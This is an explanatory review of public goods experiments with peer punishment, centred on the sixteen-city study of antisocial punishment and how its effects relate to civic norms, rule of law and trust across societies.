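# How the benefits of punishment depend on background civic norms

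## The public goods game and what punishment has to achieve

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a group chooses how much of an endowment to put into a shared project that benefits everyone equally. Economists use it as a simple model of situations such as paying taxes, managing a common resource or working in a team, where the group gains if its members contribute, but each member gains more by letting others contribute. A free rider contributes little or nothing and still shares the benefit. Many versions add peer punishment, in which a member can pay to reduce another member's earnings.

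Letting people punish one another raises cooperation a great deal in some societies and barely changes it in others. This is partly because some people punish not only free riders but also group members who contributed as much as the punisher did or more. Researchers call this antisocial punishment, and it is more common in countries where the public disapproves less of tax evasion and similar behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether enforcement can create cooperation or only strengthen cooperation that a society already has. The question has recently begun to matter for AI agents too, since developers can let them fine or report one another.

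### Rules and payoffs

The version of the game that matters most here is the one that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, took to sixteen cities. Four strangers play anonymously through computers. Each receives 20 tokens, which the experimenters later exchange for money, and decides how many to keep and how many to put into the project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including any who put in nothing. A player's earnings for the round are therefore:

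20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of the group

A player who contributes a token gets back 0.4, losing 0.6 whatever the other three do. The group receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 tokens for it, a net gain of 0.6. Each player ends with 20 tokens if all four keep everything, and with 0.4 × 80 = 32 if all four contribute everything. But one free rider among three full contributors ends with 44, while the contributors end with 24 each. A lone full contributor among three free riders ends with 8.

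In the version with punishment, each round has a second stage in which players see what each of the others contributed and can assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Players don't learn who punished them. The same four people play ten rounds with punishment and, for comparison, ten without.

### Two thresholds

In this game, punishment has to make contributing worthwhile for the individual and bring in enough extra contributions to cover its own cost. The threshold for each requirement is calculated from the payoff rules above, not taken from the experimental papers.

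Each token contributed loses the player 0.6, and each punishment point received takes away 3. For a player who cares only about money in the current round, contributing pays only if each extra token lowers the expected punishment by more than 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2 points. Over the full endowment of 20 tokens, this means that someone who contributes nothing must expect to receive over 4 points more than someone who contributes everything.

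So the incentive to contribute depends on how much more punishment low contributors receive than high contributors, and punishing high contributors shrinks that difference. The table gives an invented example in which the other three players contribute 10 tokens each.

| Whom the others punish | Points for contributing 0 | Points for contributing 20 | Fall in points per token | Earnings from contributing 0 | Earnings from contributing 20 |
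|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 20 |
| Free riders only | 6 | 0 | 0.3 | 14 | 20 |
| Free riders heavily, full contributors lightly | 6 | 2 | 0.2 | 14 | 14 |
| Everyone alike | 6 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 2 |

A single resentful player could cancel the incentive created by six points aimed at free riders by assigning two points to full contributors. When everyone receives the same punishment, the free rider is again 12 tokens ahead of the full contributor, as they would be without punishment, but both are 18 tokens poorer.

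The group's threshold is harder to meet. A punishment point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, and a contributed token creates only 0.6. Each point must therefore bring about 4 ÷ 0.6, or roughly 6.7, extra contributed tokens for the group to break even. A free rider who gives one more token in each of the next seven rounds just makes up for the tokens destroyed by one point, which is why punishment tends to look better in long games than in short ones. A threat of punishment also destroys no tokens if nobody has to carry it out. Gächter (2014), in *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order*, describes a fifty-round experiment in which contributions quickly reached very high levels, while the frequency of punishment fell below 10 percent in the second half.

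Punishment can easily raise contributions without covering its cost. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran the game under 360 different sets of conditions with 7,100 online participants. In their first wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment. But average group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everyone contributed everything. Depending on the conditions, the effect of punishment ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain.

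Alsobay and colleagues also found that the cost of a punishment point and the damage it does, which set both thresholds, were almost no help in predicting where punishment would work, though they allow that a flaw in their statistical model might explain this. Whether the players could talk to each other was by far the best predictor. Whether punishment meets the thresholds depends on how the players behave. All the participants came from the same kind of online pool, so differences between societies cannot explain the spread in results. The design of the game matters a good deal by itself, and anyone who attributes the success or failure of punishment to culture has to take that into account.

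### How punishment came to look like a general remedy

Two sets of experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter did much to prompt the modern interest in peer punishment. In the earlier set, reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), 112 students in Zurich played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four, and others were regrouped at random after every round. The endowment and the return from the project were the ones given above, but each punishment point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for the round, and the price rose steeply, from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. The thresholds of 0.2 points and 6.7 tokens therefore do not apply to this experiment.

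If every player were selfish and rational, and knew that the others were too, the possibility of punishment should have changed nothing. Nobody would pay to punish in the last round, because they would gain nothing from it. Everyone would foresee this and contribute nothing in that round, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier round. But the students contributed much more when punishment was possible. In the fixed groups, average contributions were 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. By the last round, the averages were 3.2 without punishment and 18.2 with it, and 82.5 percent of the players who could punish were contributing everything they had. In the changing groups, the averages over all rounds were 3.7 without punishment and 11.5 with it.

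Earnings improved more slowly. Both kinds of group earned less with punishment at first, because players punished a lot in the early rounds. The fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round onward, and the changing groups only in the last two. In the final round, punishment raised earnings by about 20 percent in the fixed groups and 10 percent in the changing groups.

Fehr and Gächter designed their 2002 experiments so that punishers could not benefit later from having punished. As Gächter describes them, players met entirely new people in each of six rounds. Here each token spent on punishment took three from the target. More than 80 percent of the players punished at least once, and contributions rose from round to round. Because the benefit of disciplining a free rider went to whoever met that person next, this kind of punishment came to be called altruistic.

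Other researchers saw the result as an answer to an old puzzle. In *Homo reciprocans*, a commentary in *Nature*, Bowles and Gintis (2002) wrote that cooperation unravels when some people take advantage of it and that altruistic punishment "sustains cooperation". Later work seemed to support them. In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) pooled 187 results from experiments on rewards and punishments and found that punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for psychology. They added that an effective incentive can still be an inefficient solution, because monitoring and sanctioning people takes resources.

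Experiments of this design in the United States and Western Europe had always found that punishment increased cooperation. But when Herrmann and colleagues ran the experiment in a wider range of places, punishment did not significantly raise contributions in five of their sixteen cities.

### Punishing is itself a public good

Punishment has a free-rider problem of its own. If Alice pays to punish a free rider who then starts to contribute, Bill gains as much as Alice does without paying anything. Gächter calls someone like Bill, who contributes to the project but leaves the punishing to others, a second-order free rider. If everyone reasons as Bill does, nobody punishes and the threat of punishment disappears.

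Alice spends 1 token on a punishment point and gets back 0.4 tokens for each extra token the target later contributes, so she breaks even if the target contributes 2.5 extra tokens. That is quite possible in a fixed group with several rounds to go, but she gets nothing back when the groups change every round or the game is about to end. Her interest also differs from the group's. If the target contributes more than 2.5 extra tokens but fewer than 6.7, Alice comes out ahead and the group as a whole loses.

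In practice many people punish anyway. Gächter thinks they act mostly out of anger at free riders, with little calculation about the future, and that this makes the second-order problem less serious than theory suggests. A few such people may also be enough. The working-paper version of *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) describes a model in which a selfish minority can ruin cooperation when there is no punishment, but a minority of fair-minded punishers can enforce full cooperation when there is. The punishers get the selfish players to contribute, which gives conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do, a reason to keep contributing. In one study that Gächter reports, about half of the participants were conditional cooperators and about 30 percent were free riders.

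All of this assumes that people direct their anger at free riders, as they mostly did in Zurich. Players who contributed more than their group's average received some punishment, but far less than those who contributed below it. When Fehr and Gächter asked about this afterwards, one possible reason was that free riders who expected punishment from the cooperators were taking revenge on them. A willingness to pay for punishment solves the second-order problem equally well whether people want revenge or a fair contribution.

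### How researchers measure norms and law

To explain why players in some cities punished cooperators, Herrmann and colleagues turned to two measures of the society around them.

The term "norms of civic cooperation" refers to how unjustifiable people in a country say tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are. The World Values Survey asks a representative sample of residents to rate each from 1 (fully justified) to 10 (never justified), and a country's score is based on the average answer. Scores range from 6.75 to 9.81 across the 81 countries with data, and the countries of the sixteen cities cover nearly all of that range, from 6.91 to 9.79. Even in the lowest-scoring country, the average answer is on the disapproving side of the scale, so "weak" norms are weak only compared with those of other countries.

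Rule of law is an index of confidence in, and compliance with, a society's rules, courts, police and contracts. It combines many indicators, including the likelihood of crime and violence, into a score that can range from −2.5 to 2.5. Scores for the sixteen cities' countries range from −1.23 to 1.96.

Both scores describe a country and its average citizen, but the players were university students. Herrmann and colleagues reasonably assume that the students had absorbed the norms around them and knew roughly how well the law worked, but neither score measures what the players believed. The survey also records what people tell an interviewer they condemn, and they may well behave differently.

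### Three claims, two views

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that opportunities to punish are "socially beneficial only if complemented by strong social norms of cooperation". Statements like this can contain up to three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The mildest claim is that punishment helps more where norms are strong. A comparison between societies can support it. A meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange (2013), which looked at trust instead, similarly reports that punishment promotes cooperation more in high-trust societies.

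If an experiment finds no significant improvement from punishment where norms are weak, that does not establish that punishment doesn't help there at all, because a small sample can miss a real but modest effect. Whether punishment helps also depends on the measure used, since contributions can rise while earnings fall.

The boldest claim is that punishment cannot improve the norms themselves. Testing it requires following people who live under enforcement for some time and then observing how they behave, or what they approve of, after enforcement ends, so comparing countries at a single moment cannot settle it.

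The amplifier view includes all three claims. On this view, enforcement strengthens cooperation where good norms exist and cannot produce it where they do not. Gächter argues in its favor that courts and police cannot work if large groups in society disregard the law, so working law enforcement is already an example of successful cooperation. On the creator view, well-designed enforcement can produce cooperation, and in time good norms, where they were lacking. Balliet and colleagues trace the case for enforcement to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 for an authority strong enough to impose social order, and to the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote in 1968 that coercion may be the most effective way to make people put the common interest first. Someone who holds the creator view can accept that punishment works better where norms are strong, so the disagreement is over the other two claims.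 Much of it concerns institutional punishment, which an appointed authority or a fixed rule imposes, rather than any member who chooses to.

The Zurich experiments partly support both sides. Groups whose contributions had fallen very low recovered as soon as punishment became possible, so enforcement produced cooperation that was not there before. But in the sessions that began with punishment, contributions dropped in the first round after Fehr and Gächter removed it. Players had given more than half of their tokens on average over the ten rounds with punishment. This did not create a habit that lasted without the threat, though ten rounds is very little time for a norm to form.

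Elinor Ostrom, Robert Ellickson, Eric Posner and Avinash Dixit had earlier studied how communities keep order without much help from the state. The literature they belong to argues that informal sanctions often substitute for formal enforcement where it is missing or works badly, which implies that peer punishment should be most useful in countries where the law is weak. Herrmann and colleagues, however, found that antisocial punishment was more severe in those countries, and concluded that informal sanctions and good law are complements. The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, because Ellickson wrote about neighbours, who know each other and have to go on living side by side, whereas the players in the sixteen cities were anonymous strangers who could not tell who had punished them.

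## Sixteen cities, one game

Herrmann and colleagues tried to keep everything constant except the society around the players. They recruited 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and middle-class or upper-middle-class background, most of whom did not know one another. The participants from each city make up one participant pool. The sixteen cities were Boston, Nottingham and Melbourne; Copenhagen, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen; Minsk, Dnipropetrovsk and Samara; Athens and Istanbul; Riyadh and Muscat; and Seoul and Chengdu. The pools ranged from 40 students in Melbourne to 152 in Samara, Russia.

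Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, but accounts of the order differ. Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, who ran the experiments, write in *Culture and cooperation* (2010) that the rounds without punishment always came first. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, who reanalysed the data, write in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that the order was random in most pools. If the experimenters are right, the students had watched one another for ten rounds before anyone could punish, and some of the change between the two halves may come from that experience or from the fresh start. But the order can't easily explain the differences between cities, because it would have been the same in every pool.

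### How much punishment raised contributions

The table shows average contributions over ten rounds, out of a possible 20 tokens, in eight of the pools.

| City | Students | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 56 | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 68 | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Seoul | 84 | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Melbourne | 40 | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Samara | 152 | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
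| Muscat | 52 | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 48 | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 44 | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in eleven of the sixteen pools, counting increases that were significant only at the 10 percent level. Athens, one of the other five, had just eleven groups, so the test could have missed a modest increase there, but average contributions in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat fell slightly.

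Punishment also widened the gap in contributions between the most and least cooperative participant pools, from 6.6 tokens to 12.3. With punishment, students gave 90 percent of their endowment in Boston and 29 percent in Athens.

The averages don't show how contributions changed over the ten rounds. Without punishment, contributions declined in almost every pool, whereas with punishment they held steady or rose in all of them, even where they were low. A longer game might therefore have shown a benefit in some of the places where the ten-round game did not.

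### Melbourne and the meaning of good norms

Punishment could greatly increase cooperation even where students cooperated little without it. Students in Melbourne contributed less without punishment than those in any other city, and punishment raised their contributions the most. Nottingham was similar, with average contributions of 6.9 tokens without punishment and 15.0 with it. Students in Dnipropetrovsk gave 10.6 tokens without punishment, the second-highest average, but only 10.9 with it.

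Melbourne's exact rank means little because its pool contained only ten groups, but the sixteen cities together show the same thing. Calculated from the published averages, the rank correlation between contributions without punishment and the gain from punishment is −0.10. Cities that start low have more room to gain, which pulls this figure down. But the correlation between contributions without punishment and contributions with it is only 0.31, and with sixteen pools neither figure is distinguishable from zero. *Homo homini lupus* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013), a review of research on antisocial punishment, describes a similar contrast between American and Romanian students, who cooperated about equally without punishment. When they could punish, the Americans mostly punished free riders, while the Romanians often punished both free riders and cooperators.

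The survey score for civic norms measures what people condemn, so a group can have good norms and still cooperate little when nobody enforces anything. Someone can keep most of their tokens because everyone else does, yet accept that a person who does this deserves a penalty. If that describes the students in Melbourne, punishment worked there because they agreed about who deserved it.

People's first-round contributions may reflect their norms better than their average contributions over ten rounds, which also depend on how quickly they lose patience with one another. Bryson and colleagues counted the students who contributed everything in the first round, before they knew anything about their group. Pools with more of these students had less antisocial punishment (correlation −0.62).

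Melbourne fits the amplifier view poorly, because punishment nearly tripled contributions among participants who had been contributing very little, as the creator view would predict. The amplifier view could still be right if these participants already had good norms that needed punishment to take effect. But showing this would require evidence from outside the game, because inferring good norms only from the fact that punishment worked would make the amplifier view true by definition.

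### Who punished whom

Students in every pool punished free riders to a similar degree, with only weakly significant differences between pools. In Boston, for example, they spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had given up to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens on someone who had given at least 11 less. Antisocial punishment differed greatly between pools. Students in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham punished almost nobody who had given more than they had, while those in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh punished such people heavily.

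Herrmann and colleagues compared the pools' ranking on antisocial punishment with their rankings on other measures. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Antisocial punishment had a rank correlation of −0.90 with average contributions under punishment and −0.76 with the rate at which punishment increased contributions. It had a correlation of −0.87 with the disciplining effect of punishment, which is how much more a below-average contributor gave in the next round for each punishment point received.

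The last figure is what one would expect from the payoffs, since punishing high contributors weakens the incentive to give more. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that students in some places may have felt less ashamed when others punished them for giving little. Antisocial punishment doesn't reliably make cooperators stop cooperating. Bryson and colleagues report that nearly 80 percent of players who received no punishment gave the same amount in the next round. Only about 20 percent did so after punishment from a higher contributor, and the rest were much more likely to raise their contribution than to lower it. About 40 percent gave the same amount after antisocial punishment, and the changes among the rest went in no particular direction. Players could not see who had punished them, so a cooperator might have mistaken antisocial punishment for deserved punishment from someone more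 generous.

Herrmann and colleagues also compared groups within the same city. Groups with more antisocial punishment contributed less, and groups that punished free riders more contributed more. A group's first-round contributions and pattern of punishment explained about 60 percent of the variation in later contributions. Adding the group's city to the analysis raised this to 67 percent.

The participant pools that later spent most on antisocial punishment were already contributing less in the first round of the punishment game, before any punishment had occurred (a correlation of −0.78). Students may have expected antisocial punishment. Sylwester and colleagues describe an experiment in which Swiss and Russian participants accurately predicted how much of it there would be.

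Low contributions might also produce antisocial punishment by creating more occasions for it, since a player who gives little often faces people who gave as much or more. In the appendix to *When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* (2018), Fu and Putterman examined chances to punish someone who had given less than the group average but at least as much as the punisher. These made up 11.8 percent of all chances to punish in the pools with more antisocial punishment and 5.8 percent in the others. But players in the more antisocial pools also punished on a larger share of these occasions, 28.5 percent against 16.5 percent, so the number of occasions explains only part of the difference.

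People who contributed more were not punished more in any city. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes*, looked at each person's contribution in absolute terms, not relative to the punisher's. Higher contributors received less punishment everywhere except in Riyadh and Muscat, where there was no significant relationship. Even in Athens, then, contributing more brought some protection, though evidently too little to raise contributions.

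In *'Altruistic' and 'antisocial' punishers are one and the same*, Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014) compared the four members of each group and found that those who punished low contributors most often also tended to punish high contributors most often. The average correlation was positive in all sixteen cities, ranging from 0.06 in Athens to 0.65 in Riyadh. How often people punished low contributors was unrelated to how much they had contributed in the game without punishment.

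Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019), in *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, used a statistical model to sort the students into two types, 65 percent who punished only free riders and 35 percent who punished both free riders and cooperators. The second type made up 44 to 59 percent of students in the ex-Soviet and Arabic-speaking pools, but only 18 to 22 percent in the English-speaking, northern European and East Asian ones. Since both types punish free riders, a different mix changes the amount of antisocial punishment but has little effect on the punishment of free riders. Athens and Istanbul fit this pattern less well, because they had a great deal of antisocial punishment even though only 24 percent of their students were of the second type. In the version published in 2020, Bruhin and colleagues set aside the 17.7 percent of students who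 never punished, and put the share who punished both free riders and cooperators at 30.3 percent.

Groups made up entirely of people who punished both free riders and high contributors earned an average of 15.0 tokens per round, against 25.5 in groups with none of them. Members of the first groups would each have earned 20 if everyone had kept all their tokens and punished no one. Some of the gap arises because the model identifies these people by their punishment, and punishment destroys tokens. Still, a group that relies on volunteers to punish free riders may depend on many of the same people who punish its best contributors.

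### Why anyone punishes a cooperator

Revenge is the explanation for antisocial punishment with the most support in the data from the sixteen cities. Students who received more punishment in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next, even after Herrmann and colleagues controlled for everyone's contributions. The effect was highly significant in seven pools, weakly significant in two and not significant in the other seven. Sylwester and colleagues call this revenge "blind" because the students could only guess who had punished them. Revenge can't explain all antisocial punishment, since a few students punished cooperators in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished. Experiments covered later give a better view of retaliation because players can identify their punishers.

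Some people may punish cooperators because they want to end up with more than others. Each punishment point improves the punisher's earnings relative to the target's by 2 tokens, whether the target is a free rider or a cooperator. If this is the motive, antisocial punishment should vanish when a point costs both players the same. A review by Sylwester and colleagues reports that it did in one Swiss experiment. But in a study of Dutch speakers, it still made up 13 percent of all punishment when punishers lost three times as much as their targets. The review also describes an experiment in which players could only express disapproval, without affecting anyone's earnings. They continued to reprimand free riders but stopped targeting cooperators, which suggests that antisocial punishers want to do harm more than to send a message.

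In computer simulations of evolving populations by Bryson and colleagues, antisocial punishment could spread only if punishing brought the punisher a net benefit. Their best guess is that this benefit is status. The simulations can show that such a benefit would be enough for antisocial punishment to spread, but not that it exists. Punishers in the sixteen cities gained no status, because nobody could see who had punished. At most, they were acting on a habit that brings status elsewhere. An experiment with American and Indian participants, *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, offers some support for the status explanation. The Indian participants punished both partners who had stolen from them and partners who had not, but they punished theft more when it left them worse off than the thief.

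People may also punish generous group members because they resent looking bad by comparison. Sylwester and colleagues describe an American study whose participants voted to expel the most generous members of their group as well as the most selfish. The data from the sixteen cities mostly count against this explanation. If resentment were the main motive, the biggest contributors should have received the most antisocial punishment, but in most pools it fell as the target's contribution rose. Bryson and colleagues also found less antisocial punishment in groups where somebody had contributed everything. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some antisocial punishers were trying to make their targets contribute more, as when the lowest contributor in a group punishes the second lowest.

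Students might also have punished anyone who gave more or less than the group usually did. Consistent with this, Eriksson and colleagues found that players across all cities used 46 percent of their chances to punish people who gave less than the group's median, 18 percent of their chances to punish those who gave more, and only 8 percent of their chances to punish those who gave exactly the median. This pattern also makes it unlikely that antisocial punishers misunderstood the game and punished at random.

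Direct tests of conformity have found evidence against it. In *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, onlookers in the United States paid a fixed fee to punish as many players as they liked. They punished almost nobody but defectors, even in groups where most people defected. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) describes an experiment with pairs of players that varied how common cooperation was. Cooperators were punished more when most people cooperated, the opposite of what conformity would predict. Pressure to conform may be stronger in larger groups, a limitation noted in the 2024 paper, and the onlookers in the first study came from the United States, where antisocial punishment is rare.

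The last explanation is suspicion of strangers. Psychologists call a society collectivist if people do most things within close-knit networks, and individualist if they deal more freely with outsiders. Antisocial punishment was more severe in collectivist countries, where students may have seen the anonymous people in their group as outsiders. Experiments on group membership partly support this. Sylwester and colleagues describe a study in Papua New Guinea in which people did most of their antisocial punishment when the target came from another group and the person affected came from their own. In the Swiss army, however, belonging to a different platoon made no difference to antisocial punishment until the researchers made the platoons compete. People may punish strangers antisocially only if they also see them as rivals.

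These motives can easily coexist in one person. Many of the experiments designed to separate them took place in rich Western countries, so they provide little evidence about which one accounts for the gap between Boston and Muscat.

### What the country scores can explain

Herrmann and colleagues estimated how the number of punishment points students assigned varied with their country's scores for civic norms and rule of law, controlling for the contributions of everyone in the group, the round and the student's background. They treated every chance to punish someone as a separate observation, which gave them more than 8,000 observations for punishment of free riders and nearly 20,000 for antisocial punishment. Because students assigned no points in most cases, the researchers used a Tobit model, which assumes an underlying inclination to punish that leads to actual punishment only when it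 is above zero.

The table shows how this inclination changes with each score when the model includes both.

| One point more on | Punishing free riders | Antisocial punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of civic cooperation (1 to 10) | +0.37 | −0.74 |
| Rule of law (−2.5 to 2.5) | +0.07, not significant | −0.62 |

Students from countries with stronger civic norms punished free riders more and cooperators less. Stronger rule of law was also associated with less punishment of cooperators, known as antisocial punishment, but with no clear difference in punishment of free riders. From the lowest- to the highest-scoring country in the experiment, the inclination to punish antisocially falls by about 2.1 points for civic norms and 2.0 for rule of law, so neither has a clearly larger effect. Both effects are modest compared with the unexplained variation between individual decisions, which has a standard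 deviation of 5.6 points. Because the two scores overlap, the coefficient for civic norms depends on whether the model includes rule of law. Without it, the coefficient is −1.09, about 50% larger in size than with it.

The number of observations makes these results look more certain than they are. The sixteen cities are in only fifteen countries, and everyone in a country has the same score. Herrmann and colleagues accounted for similarities between decisions within each group of four, but not across a whole city.

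Almost every country had only one pool, so it is also hard to separate the effect of the country from that of the university. Switzerland was the exception, and its two pools behaved much alike. Students in Zurich gave 9.3 tokens without punishment and 16.2 with it, and students in St. Gallen gave 10.1 and 16.7. Gächter and colleagues sorted the pools into six cultural areas and found that behaviour was largely similar within each area but differed significantly between them. This makes it less likely that the results reflect peculiarities of individual universities. However, Sylwester and colleagues note that punishment did not raise cooperation in an experiment with pairs of players in Beijing, although it had raised contributions from 8.0 tokens to 13.9 in Chengdu. The Beijing researchers attributed this to the different game.

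Using only students made the pools comparable but may have distorted the level of antisocial punishment. Sylwester and colleagues also discuss a one-round experiment in Russia, where antisocial punishment was high in both urban and rural areas. People with university degrees did more of it than others. If that holds elsewhere, student pools could make antisocial punishment look more common than it is in the general population.

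The biggest obstacle to a causal reading is that many national characteristics are correlated. Antisocial punishment was also more severe in countries that were poorer, less democratic and less individualistic, and in those where people accept large differences in power. Sylwester and colleagues, one of whom had helped run the original experiment, say it is difficult to work out which of these matter most, and note that national income is highly correlated with rule of law. They also find it somewhat circular to explain behavior by rule of law, because the index partly measures how people behave. Bryson and colleagues ask whether a readiness to punish cooperators might weaken the rule of law, or whether some other factor produces both.

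An experiment in southern Europe shows that the surrounding society does not fully determine whether punishment helps. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, confirmed that antisocial punishment damaged cooperation in a standard public goods game there. When they changed one rule, so that what the group received depended on its lowest contribution instead of the total, punishment raised contributions substantially. Participants also punished less and were better off. Civic norms and courts were the same in both games, so changing the design was enough to make enforcement work where it had been failing. The result supports the creator view's emphasis on well-designed enforcement, although this design suits only tasks in which one person's failure holds everybody back.

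### Formal law and informal sanctions

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that formal law and informal sanctions are complements, each working better when the other is strong. Their argument depends on how people see revenge. Where people trust the courts and police to be effective and fair, they frown on revenge, so there is less antisocial punishment and ordinary disapproval can discourage free riding. The rule of law made no clear difference to how much people punished free riders, though one might expect more of this punishment where the law is weak if informal sanctions were a substitute for it. Students in badly governed countries were willing to punish, but they directed much more of their punishment at cooperators than students elsewhere did.

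This conclusion rests on the same comparison of fifteen countries, which doesn't establish that better courts would reduce antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues also draw a lesson that fits the amplifier view less well. They see the damage done by antisocial punishment as a further reason for modern societies to leave punishment to the state. If peer punishment fails in places with weak norms because people aim it at cooperators, an authority that punished only free riders might succeed there. The experiment included no such authority, so it didn't test this possibility.

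## What larger comparisons across countries show

The sixteen-city experiment covered only fifteen countries, too few to show which features of a society make punishment work. To find out, other researchers have pooled experiments from many laboratories and run new ones in other countries.

### Does punishment replace trust or depend on it?

Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, tested two opposite predictions. The first is that punishment should help most where trust is low. People there hold back because they expect others to free ride, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to expect better. Where trust is high, most people would contribute anyway, so punishment is wasteful. The second is that punishment needs trust to work. People who trust one another can count on others to help discipline free riders, and a punished free rider is likely to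 feel guilty. Where trust is low, a punished free rider is more likely to get angry and retaliate.

Balliet and Van Lange collected 83 results from 33 papers, covering 7,361 participants in 18 countries. Every experiment followed Fehr and Gächter's design and compared people who could punish with people who could not. They measured trust using international surveys in which people answered whether most people can be trusted or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". Because most of the players were students, they estimated the share of trusting answers among people aged about 21. They doubled that percentage to get each country's score, which ranged from 8.6 in Turkey to 165.8 in Denmark.

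Overall, punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after correcting for unfavourable results that probably went unpublished. The effect was larger in countries with more trust. Balliet and Van Lange treated trust as a continuous scale, so they reported no separate figures for high-trust and low-trust societies, but a simple average of their country figures is 0.40 for the nine countries with the lowest trust and 1.28 for the other nine. Israel and Saudi Arabia are clear exceptions. Punishment worked well in Israel (1.03), where trust is low, but failed in Saudi Arabia (−0.15), which had the third-highest trust score.

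This is evidence against the idea that punishment replaces trust. It supports the mildest claim of the amplifier view, that punishment helps more where norms are strong, but an average effect of 0.40 is hard to reconcile with the claim that it does nothing elsewhere. Balliet and Van Lange also think that successful enforcement builds trust as well as depending on it, which is close to the creator view, but their analysis can't test this.

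### Where the low-trust evidence comes from

The meta-analysis draws partly on the sixteen-city experiment, which supplied 15 of its 83 results, including the only results for 10 of the 18 countries. The table shows the nine countries with the lowest trust. It has fewer results than the full collection because Balliet and Van Lange merged results that shared a comparison group.

| Country | Trust score | Effect of punishment | Results | From the sixteen cities |
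|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 8.6 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| South Africa | 33.9 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 |
| Belarus | 48.2 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Israel | 49.5 | 1.03 | 4 | 0 |
| Greece | 51.6 | −0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia | 56.6 | 0.03 | 7 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 59.0 | 0.70 | 15 | 1 |
| United States | 59.2 | 0.81 | 15 | 1 |
| Ukraine | 60.7 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |

Gächter and Herrmann, who helped run the sixteen-city experiment, also ran the other six Russian experiments. Other research teams therefore supplied only five of the 16 results from low-trust countries, excluding Britain and the United States. Four are from Israel, where punishment worked well, and one is from South Africa, where it had a small effect.

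Experiments other than those in the sixteen cities suggest the same link between trust and the effect of punishment. Across the eight countries with such results, the rank correlation between the two is 0.74, calculated from the published country figures, though eight countries is a very small sample.

Differences in design also complicate the comparison. The meta-analysis includes nine one-round experiments, seven of them from Russia or South Africa. Punishment has little time to work in a single round. Even in Switzerland, its effect in one-round games was only about 0.3, compared with more than 1 in most of the longer experiments. In Samara, where the game lasted ten rounds, the effect was 0.39, much higher than the Russian average of 0.03. The Israeli experiments lasted eighteen rounds. Balliet and Van Lange adjusted for the number of rounds and for whether groups stayed together, and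 trust still mattered. But because most of the one-round games come from low-trust countries, the adjustment relies heavily on a few Swiss results.

Results also varied widely within a single country. Dutch experiments produced effects from −0.09 to 4.51, a wider range than that of the country averages. Trust alone explained 11 percent of the variation between results, and adding group size, the number of rounds and whether groups stayed together raised this to 38 percent. Alsobay and colleagues also found that the effect of punishment depended on combinations of design features, including the length of the game and whether players could see one another's earnings. Researchers who pool results to compare countries can easily mistake these design differences for differences in culture.

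### Similar cooperation, different effects of punishment

*Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022), a much larger meta-analysis, combined 1,506 studies of cooperation among strangers in 70 societies. Balliet worked on this analysis too. After adjusting for ten characteristics of the studies, the researchers found very little difference between societies in how much people cooperated, which seems at first to undermine the idea that societies differ. They had registered 17 hypotheses in advance, about factors such as trust, the rule of law and religion, and none of these factors explained the remaining differences. Comparisons of regions and states within the United States gave a similar result.

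Punishment can have different effects in two societies that cooperate equally, because they may differ in whom they punish or in how the people they punish respond. Spadaro and colleagues studied how much people cooperate, while Balliet and Van Lange studied how much cooperation changes when people can punish. Students in Boston and Muscat contributed almost the same amount without punishment, but punishment raised contributions in Boston and not in Muscat.

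If Spadaro and colleagues are right, though, people in countries where punishment fails don't start out less cooperative than people elsewhere. That would rule out one simple version of the amplifier view, in which punishment fails because initial cooperation is low. The norms that matter would have to be about punishment itself, as the results from Melbourne also suggest.

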